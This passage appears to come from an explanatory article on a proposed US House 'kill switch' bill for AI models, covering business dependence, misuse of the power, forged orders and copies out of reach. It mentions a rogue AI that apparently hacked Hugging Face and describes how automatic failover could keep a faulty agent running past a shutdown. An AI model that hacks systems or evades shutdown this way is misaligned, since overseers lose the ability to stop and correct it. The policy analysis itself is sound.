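Shutting a model down can harm businesses that depend on it. Mondaq describes an accountancy firm whose AI agent enters new clients in the billing system, runs the legal checks and sends out the contracts. The firm might manage without the agent for a few days, but losing it for months could be disastrous. The firm would probably get no compensation, because AI providers usually exclude liability for such a suspension in their contracts, as Anthropic does in its standard terms.

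The House bill would address part of this problem by requiring officials, when they write the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether companies should be able to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Customers can also prepare by listing which model each of their processes relies on and arranging an alternative.

However, these preparations can also undermine the shutdown. If an agent program switches automatically to a second provider when the first stops responding, the switch keeps payroll running, but it can also keep an agent running that has gone wrong. A company could avoid this by requiring an employee to approve the switch for any agent that can move money or delete data.

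### Misuse of the power

The bill would let the Trump administration decide when to use the switch, which The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls the catch. An administration could use the power against a company it disliked, or threaten to.

The bill contains some protection against this. The Secretary would have to report every order to Congress, and a company could challenge an order in a federal appeals court, though it would have to obey in the meantime. The company could also ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The bill sets no deadline for the court, so even an unjustified order could keep a model offline for weeks.

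Kennedy's version avoids the danger by leaving the decision to companies, so it would do nothing about a company that misjudges the warning signs, as OpenAI did. A compromise would let officials order a short pause on their own authority but require a judge's approval to extend it.

The June directive gave other countries a further reason to object, because it cut off British users without warning. Mondaq points out that running the model in a British data centre would not have helped, because the company could still have shut it down from abroad. A member of the British Parliament has proposed letting the UK government shut down an AI system, or the data centre running it, if there are reasonable grounds to think that the system is compromised and would probably injure people or disrupt essential services on a large scale. Britain could then stop a dangerous system on its own territory,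 but it still couldn't make a foreign company restore a system that the company had shut down.

### The switch as a target

A critic of the House bill, quoted in Computer Weekly, warns that a shutdown button at every major AI company would be a target for anyone who wanted to steal it, fake a shutdown order or demand a ransom.

For hosted models, a shutdown switch would add less risk of theft than it may seem, because providers can already cut off access and must already protect the controls for doing so. A faster and more precise switch would still be a more attractive target. Requiring two employees to approve its use would make a stolen password less dangerous but would slow the shutdown somewhat.

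Forged orders are a newer risk. The June directive arrived as a letter, and a company with 90 minutes to withdraw a product has little time to check whether a letter is genuine. Digitally signed orders, or a call back to a known number, would expose most forgeries, but the House bill doesn't require either.

### Copies that an order can't reach

The same critic objects that criminals can use open models or foreign copies that no US order can reach, so the bill "controls providers, not crime". This is true, and it limits what any duty on developers can achieve. The objection is weaker when the aim is to stop accidents at the largest companies, which run their most capable models on their own or rented servers.

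Perez proposes to extend the duty beyond developers. Every site where an agentic system could be halted would have to maintain the ability to halt it, and supervisors and independent evaluators would have a right to the evidence needed to justify a stop. Officials could also order a stop at the infrastructure level. For example, if a criminal ran a downloaded model on rented servers, an official could order the cloud company to switch them off, even though the model's developer had no control over that copy. The official would still have to identify the cloud company, and the order would have no force if the servers were in a country that refused to cooperate.
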